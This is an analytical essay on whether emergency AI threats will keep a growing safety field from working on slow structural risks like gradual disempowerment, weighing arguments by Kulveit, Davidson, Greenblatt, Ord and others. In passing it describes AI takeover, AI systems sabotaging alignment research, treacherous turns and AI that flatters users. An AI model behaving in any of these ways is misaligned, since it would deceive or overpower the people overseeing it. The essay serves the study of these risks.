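# Whether acute AI crises will keep slow threats neglected as the safety field grows

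## Slow and acute AI threats, and who works on them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Some of these harms would arrive suddenly, and others would build up over years. The field is growing, but it is an open question whether anyone will be free to work on the slow harms, or whether a series of emergencies will occupy new people as fast as they join.

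An acute threat is an AI danger that does its damage within hours to months and demands an immediate response. If a hacker uses an AI system to break into the computers that run a power grid, somebody has to find the intrusion and shut it down that week. Other acute threats include AI help with biological weapons and an attempt by an AI system to seize control from its operators. A slow structural threat builds up over years through incentives and institutions, without any single attacker or event. If a government came to draw most of its revenue from taxing AI profits instead of wages, for example, it would gradually have less reason to care what its citizens want.

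Some researchers favor deferral, which means leaving slow threats to later researchers or AI systems. They expect these threats to be handled better then, because the field will have more people and better AI tools. Others worry about crowding out, in which emergency work takes people, money or attention that would otherwise have gone to slow threats. If crowding out is strong, emergencies will keep the later field just as busy even though it is larger.

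### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known slow structural threat is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in each. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers two reasons why these systems mostly give people what they want. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on human work and thought, so they stop functioning if they treat people badly enough. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

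One slow threat is economic. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working, and firms earn it back by selling them things they want. If AI systems do most of the work, households no longer get that money through wages, and firms have less reason to produce for them. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions on principle would lose ground to a competitor that did not.

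States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. A government that lives on wage taxes has a reason to educate its citizens, and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes AI profits and automates its police doesn't depend on its citizens in either of these ways. The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. The analogy is suggestive, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives presumably matter too.

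The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, and an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves would weaken that limit.

All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because their combined effect could still drift away from what people want.

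Kulveit and colleagues argue that if wages collapse and the state redistributes income, the problem moves from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state, so they lose the leverage that taxpayers have had over governments, and the state gains leverage over them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. The argument covers the economy, the state and culture together because a weakening in one makes the others harder to use as a remedy.

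The process could end in lock-in, the point after which a loss of human influence can no longer be reversed. People would need wages, votes or the threat of unrest to win their influence back, and they would already have lost these. Household income could also look healthy for years while this happens. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse before automation is complete. They also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich in absolute terms while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions.

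This argument rests on mechanism and historical analogy, and nobody has measured the drift it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues ask for measurements that would help, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. It lists objections, including that good solutions may not exist and that AI systems may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe this large if they are not scheming against people.

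### Slow causes with sudden endings

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divides such risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, and the usual example is a superintelligent system that takes over resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers a collapse.

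In her illustration, set in 2040, years of AI-made disinformation have worn down public trust. Automation has removed nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance is everywhere, and household devices are full of security holes. None of these problems is existential by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people do not believe their governments, and countries busy with their own unrest fail to coordinate.

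The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks does not quite match the one between acute and slow threats. Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions include acute threats such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, and the final catastrophe in her scenario begins with a blackout. A safety field organised around emergencies would at least respond to that blackout, though it might never study why the blackout was fatal. The same field could entirely miss the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it requires no such emergency. The economy can keep growing while people lose their say in it.

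For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes centralised control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. She also asks safety researchers to give compounding social harms as much attention as the failures of superintelligent systems. Her case rests on a thought experiment and on analogies with power grids and financial markets. These better support the claim that accumulation is possible than the claim that it deserves equal attention.

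### What Google DeepMind takes on

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the leading AI developer Google DeepMind, sorts the risks of severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI) by their cause. It defines AGI as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Risk | What happens | Place in the 2025 paper |
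|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI system to do harm, against the developer's intent | In scope |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | In scope |
| Mistakes | The AI system does harm without knowing that it will | Out of scope: ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm unlikely |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Out of scope: each risk often needs its own approach, and a developer has trouble addressing it |

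Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk. That category would also include fast threats, such as trading programs that trigger one another and crash a market in minutes.

Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because these often require "new norms or institutions to shape powerful dynamics in the world", which an AI company cannot easily supply. They add that some of their technical work should still help. For example, if developers can train models to follow any given target, regulators can hold models to loosely worded rules.

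Shah and colleagues' reason for leaving out structural risks is about fit. They do not call these risks small or say that misuse and misalignment have left the company too busy for them. By their reasoning, DeepMind would leave structural risks out of such a paper even in a year without acute crises. A shortage of structural research at AI companies is therefore weak evidence that acute threats crowd it out, because the companies may regard the work as someone else's. The shortage does mean that much of the work has to come from universities, small institutes and governments.

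### How many people there are

The most useful public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one) as of September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Those totals imply growth of about 40% a year. The curves he fits to the whole period since 2010 give slower rates, 21% a year for technical staff and around 30% for non-technical staff.

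These numbers are rough. McAleese found organisations with Google searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical staff, where McAleese had 10, and said the list leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do safety work under another name. Another commenter, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on something relevant to advanced AI. The Berkeley commenter expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right. The true figure could plausibly be 2,000 but is unlikely to be as low as 500.

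No comparable count seems to exist for 2026. Insiders estimated this spring that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships during the year, about twice McAleese's figure for the entire field. Many of them will not find jobs in the field, partly because there are few experienced researchers to supervise them.

Information about funding is worse. Insiders estimate that a few dozen grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with probably more than half of it coming from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The estimates exclude what companies and governments spend on their own safety teams, and no public breakdown separates spending on slow threats from spending on acute ones.

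Nobody seems to have counted the people working on slow structural threats either, but McAleese's lists allow a crude estimate. They include 5 people at the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University, which led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*; 8 at the research institute Forethought; and 2 at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. These 15 people make up a little over 1% of the field. A broader count could add the AI Objectives Institute (16) and David Krueger's research group (15), which each had a member who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two groups working on the alignment of many AI systems at once (11 in total). That would bring the total to 57, or about 5%, though most of the extra people surely spend their time on other things. Neither figure includes lone academics.

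A commenter asked McAleese whether his analysis covered gradual disempowerment. He replied that the technical organisations cover many areas, but that most of their staff work on empirical topics such as aligning language models and making them resistant to manipulation. He named misalignment and misuse as risks this work addresses, but did not mention gradual disempowerment.

The definition of slow threats could change these figures more than any counting error. Kasirzadeh treats surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and job loss as possible ingredients of an existential catastrophe. On her view, a good part of AI ethics research is work on slow threats. There is a great deal of this work, and most of it is not on McAleese's lists. Counting only research on the permanent loss of human influence gives a few dozen people at most.

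### The crowding-out claim

It helps to break the claim into premises that evidence could separately support or undermine.

1. The safety field grows.
2. Emergencies grow at least as fast, measured by the labour they take up.
3. Emergencies get first call on labour. When an emergency and a slow threat compete for the same person or the same money, the emergency wins.
4. Slow threats do serious harm, or reach lock-in, before the emergencies end.

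The premise that the field is growing has the best support, at least up to 2025. One reader of McAleese's graphs thought the curves were already flattening, but McAleese replied that the year was not over and his data for it were incomplete. Acute crises would crowd out work on slow threats more easily in a stagnant field, so the argument doesn't strictly need growth. It includes the premise because growth is the main reason to expect the shortage of work on slow threats to end on its own.

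Testing the premise that emergencies grow at least as fast as the field requires measuring the labour they take, which is harder than counting incidents. A hundred small incidents might take less staff time than one large one. Even if the premise holds, the labour left for slow threats need not shrink. If the field's total labour and the labour spent on emergencies both double, the remainder doubles too. The number of people working on slow threats falls only if emergency work grows faster than the field for long enough.

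Whether an emergency pulls people away from slow threats probably depends on whether they have the skills to help with it. A security engineer at an AI company will drop other work when an intruder is in the system. A political scientist studying rentier states cannot do much about the intruder and has little reason to stop their own work. Kulveit and colleagues call for economists, historians, sociologists and political scientists, so the two kinds of work may draw on partly separate groups of people. If so, emergencies would have to crowd out work on slow threats through what the two share, mainly funders, senior managers and the attention of governments.

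Timing is the least settled part, and it depends on how AI develops. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses "crunch time" for the short period when AI is already speeding up AI research but is not yet uncontrollable. How much AI could contribute to safety in that period depends on automability, the degree to which AI can do a given kind of research without human work. Shah and colleagues consider a runaway acceleration of research plausible and expect that, if it happens, AI may have to do more of the safety work.

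If crunch time comes early and AI turns out to be good at structural research, several years of neglect may do little harm. If people lose their influence before then, AI's help will come too late. Some of the damage could begin before AI can do people's jobs, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people and firms that expect automation stop investing in human skills. Estimates of the timing are mostly personal guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote one from the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 40% chance that humanity would gradually cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. That is a very high estimate, and few people in the field have published comparable ones.

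### Three meanings of neglectedness

80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large in scale, solvable and neglected. A neglected problem is one that receives little work, which can mean little in absolute terms, as a share of the field, or relative to what the problem needs. These three measures can move in different directions. If a field grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 while the number working on slow threats grows from 20 to 40, slow threats receive more work in absolute terms, but their share of the field falls from 2% to 1.3%. Whether they become less neglected relative to need depends on how the need changes. If they need 100 people throughout, coverage rises from 20% to 40%, but if the need grows from 100 to 400, coverage falls to 10%.

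People who disagree about deferral can therefore both be right about the figures. Those who expect a bigger field to look after slow threats are usually thinking of absolute numbers, which have probably grown, since McAleese dates ACS to 2023 and Formation Research to 2025. People who complain that the field ignores slow threats are often thinking of the share of the field that works on them, which is somewhere between 1% and 5% on the crude count above.

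Whether the work can wait depends on how many people it needs, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Kulveit and colleagues propose a research programme that includes new economic and political statistics, limits on what AI systems may own, faster democratic procedures, and a theory of how to keep a society of people and machines serving human interests. Fifteen people could not do all of that, and fifty probably could not either. The number needed may also rise as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI, so a field that adds a few structural researchers every year could still be falling behind.

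## The dispute over leaving gradual disempowerment to later researchers

The clearest case for letting this work wait comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and described them as "very rough". He argues for waiting in only a few sentences. Most of the notes, and most of the replies, are about whether gradual disempowerment is likely at all. The two questions are easy to confuse because an unlikely threat and a threat that can wait both end up with few people working on them.

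### The case for waiting

Davidson starts with threats that he thinks cannot wait: an AI takeover, and an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. By the time either becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and the AI systems or people behind it will fight hard against any resistance, so the defences have to exist beforehand.

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would leave people more time. They could watch it begin, understand it much better than anyone can today, and respond more effectively. They would also have help from powerful AI. That help is useful only if the AI does not sabotage the work, but he takes this threat to involve mild misalignment, in which AI systems have somewhat wrong aims but do not plot against anyone. And if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a very strong reason to stop it. He concludes that work on the problem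 is better left until later, though in the comments he said more tentatively that he was "not sure it's worth focussing on in advance".

The point about incentives works best in a version of the threat that Davidson finds improbable. He thinks it much more plausible that ordinary citizens lose influence while a small number of capital owners, executives and officials keep theirs. The people with the strongest reasons to act would then lack the means, because influence would rest with people who are doing well. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that if people's only income were something like a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, many would become more or less full-time activists, pressing the government to give their group more. They would have plenty of motivation but no labour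 to withhold as leverage.

Davidson treats concentration of power as a separate and more serious risk, but agrees that it could happen slowly, through markets and competition, without anyone attempting a coup. His reasons for waiting only partly apply to this slow version. People could still see it coming and use AI against it, but those best able to stop it would have the least reason to do so.

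### Whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for years

Davidson also doubts that the conditions for gradual disempowerment would last. If AI systems are badly misaligned, the danger is an ordinary takeover. If they are very well aligned, he thinks the threat mostly disappears. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems are partly aligned, and alignment would have to stay at that level for years. During that time, people could use millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human.

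He expects all this work to lead to one of two outcomes. Systems that are aligned well enough would improve their successors, which would then do better alignment work themselves. Systems that fall short would make little progress. Some might be sabotaging the research, which is the takeover threat again. Others might care only about earning their reward. These would have no reason to hide what they were doing, so people would probably notice and try to fix them.

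Davidson allows for exceptions, and he built a long scenario to test his view. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own projects. Rival countries cannot agree to slow down, because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify a promise. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

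Much of the case for waiting rests on this instability, which is the reason to expect good AI help by the time people need it. But somebody has to assign those millions of systems to alignment and keep them there. In Davidson's scenario, a shrinking fraction of economic activity goes to the problem because commerce crowds it out, even without an emergency.

### The ten-to-one guess

Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about likelihood. He guesses that total human disempowerment despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He bases this figure on an argument, not a calculation. He reasons that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. If alignment were solved, these people would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them and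 would be few enough to strike a deal, so he cannot see how they would all end up powerless.

He is also not convinced that humans as a whole would become poor. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people. AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earned their own income, states could tax it at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds.

Jan Kulveit, replying below Davidson's notes, argued that this demands more of the state. Property rights and taxes both need a state to enforce them, and that state would depend less on its citizens. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the king's name even though the king no longer has much say in how to use it. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf added that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who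 loses their pension may starve.

The same person pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however good their advice. Another commenter replied that the rules against this restrict AI systems at least as much as people. That seems right, and it suggests that the rules would favour a few well-connected humans over both AI systems and everyone else, which is again the concentration of power that Davidson expects.

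One of the paper's co-authors objected to the comparison itself, arguing that a threat can deserve attention without being as likely as a takeover, as long as it is plausible enough. Davidson accepted this point and edited his summary.

Even if Davidson's ten-to-one guess is right, gradual disempowerment arguably gets too little work. If researchers divided their time by likelihood alone, a threat one-tenth as likely as another would get one-tenth as many people, or about 9% of the two groups together. The crude count from McAleese's lists put work on slow structural threats at 1% to 5% of the field. Likelihood is only one consideration, since some problems are easier to make progress on than others. But the guess cannot justify leaving the threat almost entirely alone for now, so Davidson needs the separate argument about timing.

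### Whether people would ask AI for advice

The dispute about likelihood is largely over whether people with well-aligned AI would ask it for advice and follow it. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in an online exchange that they would. He assumes "single-single alignment", in which an AI system reliably serves one particular person. A shareholder or minister could then ask the AI whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and oppose it if so. Ordinary self-interest would be enough, without coordination.

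Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much leaders steer. In his comments on Davidson's notes, he says the person nominally in charge of a state or large corporation often serves it more than controls it. He expects government AI to serve the government as an institution, and officials to approve whatever it produces. If it served the president personally, he argues, the country would be moving from a republic to a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would fight that. Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals.

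Another participant in the exchange with Greenblatt imagined an AI adviser that does give the warning. The adviser tells its user that only massive government reform can prevent disempowerment, but says it cannot help to destabilise the government because that would be illegal. It offers some mental-health advice instead.

A commenter on Davidson's notes asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. One answer was that AI advisers would be more likely to give enough warning of everyone's death than of a future merely much worse than it could have been. If so, the warnings would be weakest for the milder kind of gradual disempowerment, in which people stay rich.

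Competition might also put people who keep control at a disadvantage. One of Greenblatt's opponents proposed a model with two teams, each made up of people and AI, in which the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. This condition handicaps Team B, so Team A survives, but Team A's people no longer control anything.

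Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, the condition puts B at almost no disadvantage, because B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and leave its people to decide later how to use the winnings. If alignment is not solved, B has to stop and work on it, and Greenblatt estimated how much this would lower B's chances. Suppose B could start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every lead in that range equally likely. Without a pause, B wins half the time. If it pauses for one month, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range, a probability of 1/3. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, B's people win and stay in charge with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

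That is a third of B's original chance, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the loss is not small. He thinks, however, that B would suffer it only once, and he would blame a failure on misaligned AI rather than on gradual disempowerment. He understood his opponents to expect a permanent "alignment tax", a continuing loss of performance from keeping AI safe. Even a small permanent tax could eventually defeat B, and a single burst of alignment work would not remove the need for rules that bind A as well.

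Duvenaud accepts that solving alignment might be enough, but he is unsure whether collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but anyone who shows it alone loses out, get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He gives the example of small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to be the first to commit irreversibly to a position, and weaker states might refuse a complicated settlement for fear that it would eventually disempower them.

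Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human advocates, who can see that other humans are pursuing their own growth. But the advocates cannot always make as much money as humans who work independently, so they become a small and weak constituency. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. Davidson answered a similar comparison by pointing out that no part of the human economy provides monkeys with goods and services, while an AI economy would provide them to people. That is a good objection as long as people still have most of the money, but Duvenaud worries about how long they would keep it.

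### Steps that nobody can undo

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, divides the future into two phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, his review of the paper. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. In Phase 2, they have to find a stable arrangement in which humans still control the future even though AI is far more capable than they are. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome for any world that gets through Phase 1. Davidson, by contrast, thinks that solving alignment would remove most of the danger.

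The two are closer on timing. Mowshowitz thinks it is highly unwise to have AI do people's "alignment homework", because they would need a well-aligned AI before they could trust its answers. Asking AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment seems much better to him, since alignment would already be solved by then. He would not want this as the main plan, but he thinks it could work.

He objects that people may take irreversible steps first. For example, if companies make human-level or superhuman AI generally available, many options for controlling what follows could disappear. Some remedies also need years of preparation, so he wants people to think about Phase 2 now.

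Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" is relative. One summary of the paper that he discusses puts the process at perhaps 5 to 10 years, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who expected extinction in 10 to 20 years but an irrecoverable loss of control in only 1 to 5. These are personal guesses, but they weaken the case for waiting, because Davidson assumes that people will see the problem while they can still fix it. If control is lost a decade before the worst effects, the clearest evidence could arrive too late to act on.

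History offers some support for this worry. In a passage Rob Wiblin quotes from their interview, Duvenaud describes the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He also mentions kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads.

A commenter on Davidson's notes disputed the example of the kings. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and rebels overthrew James II. Later British kings gave up power peacefully, knowing these precedents. On this reading, the monarchy fits the usual picture of a violent takeover better than a slow drift. The aristocracy is a better example for Duvenaud, though it lost its relative position to other humans, who still needed workers and customers.

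### Who the later AI would serve

Kulveit's essay *Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) responds to the idea of leaving gradual disempowerment to future AI. It describes a "shell game" in which people shift the burden from one system to another. They answer a worry about the economy by pointing to the state, and a worry about the state by pointing to culture. Future AI can become another system to which they shift the burden.

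He replies that weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that build the helpful AI, so it matters whom that AI serves. Suppose a government asks an advanced system how citizens can keep their influence. If the government has spent five years taking advice from weaker systems and replacing officials with them, it may no longer want the answer its citizens would want. The advanced system could be fully competent and do exactly what the government asks, and still not help the citizens.

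This disagreement is about timing, and it doesn't depend on whether Davidson's ten-to-one guess is right. Davidson compares today's researchers with later ones who have better information and tools. Kulveit asks whether those later researchers, and the people who instruct them, will still be independent. The seriousness of this problem depends on the speed of change. If only a year passes between weak AI advisers and very capable ones, institutions will have had little time to drift.

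Kulveit also argues that career and laboratory incentives steer people away from the problem. Those incentives would persist in a larger field. If employers reward work on misalignment and misuse, tripling the size of the field could just triple the number of people working on those problems. Some researchers who stay away have considered the threat and find it unlikely, and the existence of these incentives does not show that they are wrong. But it is a reason to doubt that growth alone will fill the gap.

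Over two years, Duvenaud asked many people at the major AI companies, including founders, for details of a good future after human-level AI. Almost none had given it much thought, and he heard of no plan that went much beyond solving alignment while avoiding an arms race. The closest thing he found was a checklist by the researcher Sam Bowman, which barely covered power, the state and the role of humans. This is one person's account, but it fits Shah and colleagues' decision to leave structural risks out of their paper.

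### Whether a larger community would be more persuasive

A commenter on Mowshowitz's review gave a different reason for waiting. They suggested that the main obstacle to preventing gradual disempowerment is that millions of people may see the problem and still fail to make society act. If so, today's safety community is badly placed to succeed, because it spends about $0.1 billion a year by the commenter's estimate and is asking people to believe in something that has barely begun. The commenter argued that a tiny group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020 would probably have achieved very little with the same budget and a mediocre reputation.

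The commenter was unsure of this argument, and the analogy does not really favour waiting. By 2020 the problem was visible and far more people were working on it, but they could not fix it either. Although the example suggests that early work may fail, it gives no reason to expect later work to succeed. Early researchers can also produce measurements and institutional designs for others to use, even if the public is not yet convinced.

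Duvenaud, though a co-author, was conciliatory in his reply to the commenter. He said that work on treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power, was still underfunded in absolute terms, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He thought the two might need partly different skills, which made it less important to decide how to divide effort between them. He also agreed with Greenblatt and others that AI agents loyal to particular people would eventually start working on the problem for them. But if the discipline is not ready for many people today, someone has to develop it before a larger field can work on it.

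Public opinion may already be changing. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. It connects common worries about job loss and mass surveillance to gradual disempowerment and loss of control. Safety advocates used to fear that taking up such worries would push existential risk out of legislation, but Transformer suggests that doing so may help get it in. This gives some support to the commenter's expectation that people will be easier to persuade later. But a popular issue can become partisan, and anger about layoffs may lead to help for the unemployed without any research on how to preserve human influence.

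### Who would be free to respond

Davidson's argument about timing depends on people being free to respond when gradual disempowerment becomes visible. Researchers would have to be watching the economy and the state closely enough to recognise it. Whoever controls the advanced AI would have to spend some of its labour on the problem, and governments would have to act on the results. He argues that people will have the knowledge, tools and motive to respond, but he does not discuss what other work may occupy them at the time.

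Davidson's own list of urgent threats makes this omission a problem. The AI that could help with gradual disempowerment could also help someone attempt a takeover or a coup, so that help may well arrive in the same years as the emergencies. Alignment research would compete for the same AI labour. Davidson could reply that there will be enough AI labour for everything, which is possible with millions of fast AI researchers. But people would still have to choose the questions, check the answers and persuade a government to change course, and an attempted coup would occupy many of the same people.

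## Published arguments about when a problem can wait

Davidson's case for waiting is part of an older discussion about when to work on existential risks. Participants agree that some work is worth more later, when researchers know more and have better tools. They also expect far more people to be working on these risks by then, and mostly assume that the newcomers will have time for whatever is left.

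### Five effects of timing

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. One of them, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find out that AI was not the greatest risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by working later, with better information.

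The other four favour starting early. Course setting means changing the direction of the whole effort, and doing it sooner means less work goes in the wrong direction. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, and people who make these gains early have longer to use them. Growth means using labour to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

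The remaining consideration is serial depth. Some tasks have stages that must be completed in order, just as extra workers cannot build a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth. Ord was least sure about this consideration, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

He guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much if done early. So he recommended more growth, self-improvement and course setting over the next decade, and more research on particular risks after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

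This advice depended on the date. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher expected it by 2050. The decade he set aside for growth is over, and his median for transformative AI is now 2038. By his reasoning, research on specific risks should be worth relatively more today than it was then. Gradual disempowerment is a partial exception, because so few people work on it that most of the recruiting and course setting has yet to happen.

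Serial depth may also matter more for slow threats than for technical research. Before a government can act on AI's share of GDP, statisticians have to agree how to measure it, collect several years of figures and find a trend. Hiring twice as many statisticians would not shorten the years of data collection.

### A model of early and late risks

Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that today's researchers have a special responsibility for risks that might arrive early, because nobody else will have the chance to work on them. Many more people will be able to work on risks that arrive later. He built a simple model to see how much this matters.

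The model compares two versions of the AI safety problem. In S, human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in L, it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability that people will face it (p) multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it (m).

To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then adds about as much chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant work that the problem will receive before the deadline. He also includes a factor n for how useful today's work will turn out to be, given nearsightedness. The value of work on S relative to work on L is then

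v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

He collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the early problem was less than a quarter as likely.

These numbers are very rough. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities, and five estimated each of the other factors. Multiplying all the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt says that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion, so the form of the model is more useful than its output.

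The result depends heavily on the factor of 10, which assumes that the later problem will receive ten times as much labour as the early one. Crowding out would make this assumption false. If the later problem received only three times as much labour, work on either problem would be about equally valuable, since 0.22 × 1.5 × 3 is roughly 1. If both received the same amount, the ratio would fall to 0.33, and work on the later problem would be three times as valuable as work on the early one.

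Cotton-Barratt's appendix extends the model to any two existential risks, so an acute threat can replace S and a slow threat can replace L. The medians do not apply to the new pair; Davidson, for example, would put the ratio of probabilities nearer to 10 than to 0.22. But r still includes only relevant labour, so a safety field of 20,000 people who are all investigating break-ins adds almost nothing to r for gradual disempowerment.

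The calculation also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore tries the opposite assumption, in which the work on each problem grows exponentially out of the work already done. Someone who adds 1% to the total today has then still added 1% decades later. What matters in this growth model is h, the amount of work to date:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

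Now the later problem is about one and a half times as good to work on. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models and concludes that work on late problems should mostly aim to attract more people.

For slow threats, that means building up the field now. But the growth model works only if recruits stay and recruit others, rather than leaving for each emergency. Growth work itself may also lose people to emergencies. When Ord's 2014 essay recirculated on the EA Forum in 2026, one commenter thought that promising growth projects had lost talent and resources several times in the past decade, but gave no examples, so this is weak evidence.

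### What a larger field will do without being asked

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research drew practical advice from the same expectation of growth. He argued that if AI develops gradually, commercial systems will show many alignment problems before those problems become catastrophic, and companies will assign large numbers of people to fix them. He concluded that researchers who worry about catastrophe should work on the problems they expect this larger workforce to neglect. Choosing projects then depends partly on predicting which problems will be obvious to whom, and when.

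Shlegeris was writing about alignment, but his advice seems to fit slow threats even better. A company loses customers if its product misbehaves, but not if the product slightly reduces the state's dependence on taxpayers. One person replied that companies fix the problems their customers can see and leave the ones nobody notices. Facebook users, for example, complain about clickbait, but each may be happy in an echo chamber. Someone else replied that safety research needs calendar time as well as people, because some ideas take decades to win acceptance, as evolution did.

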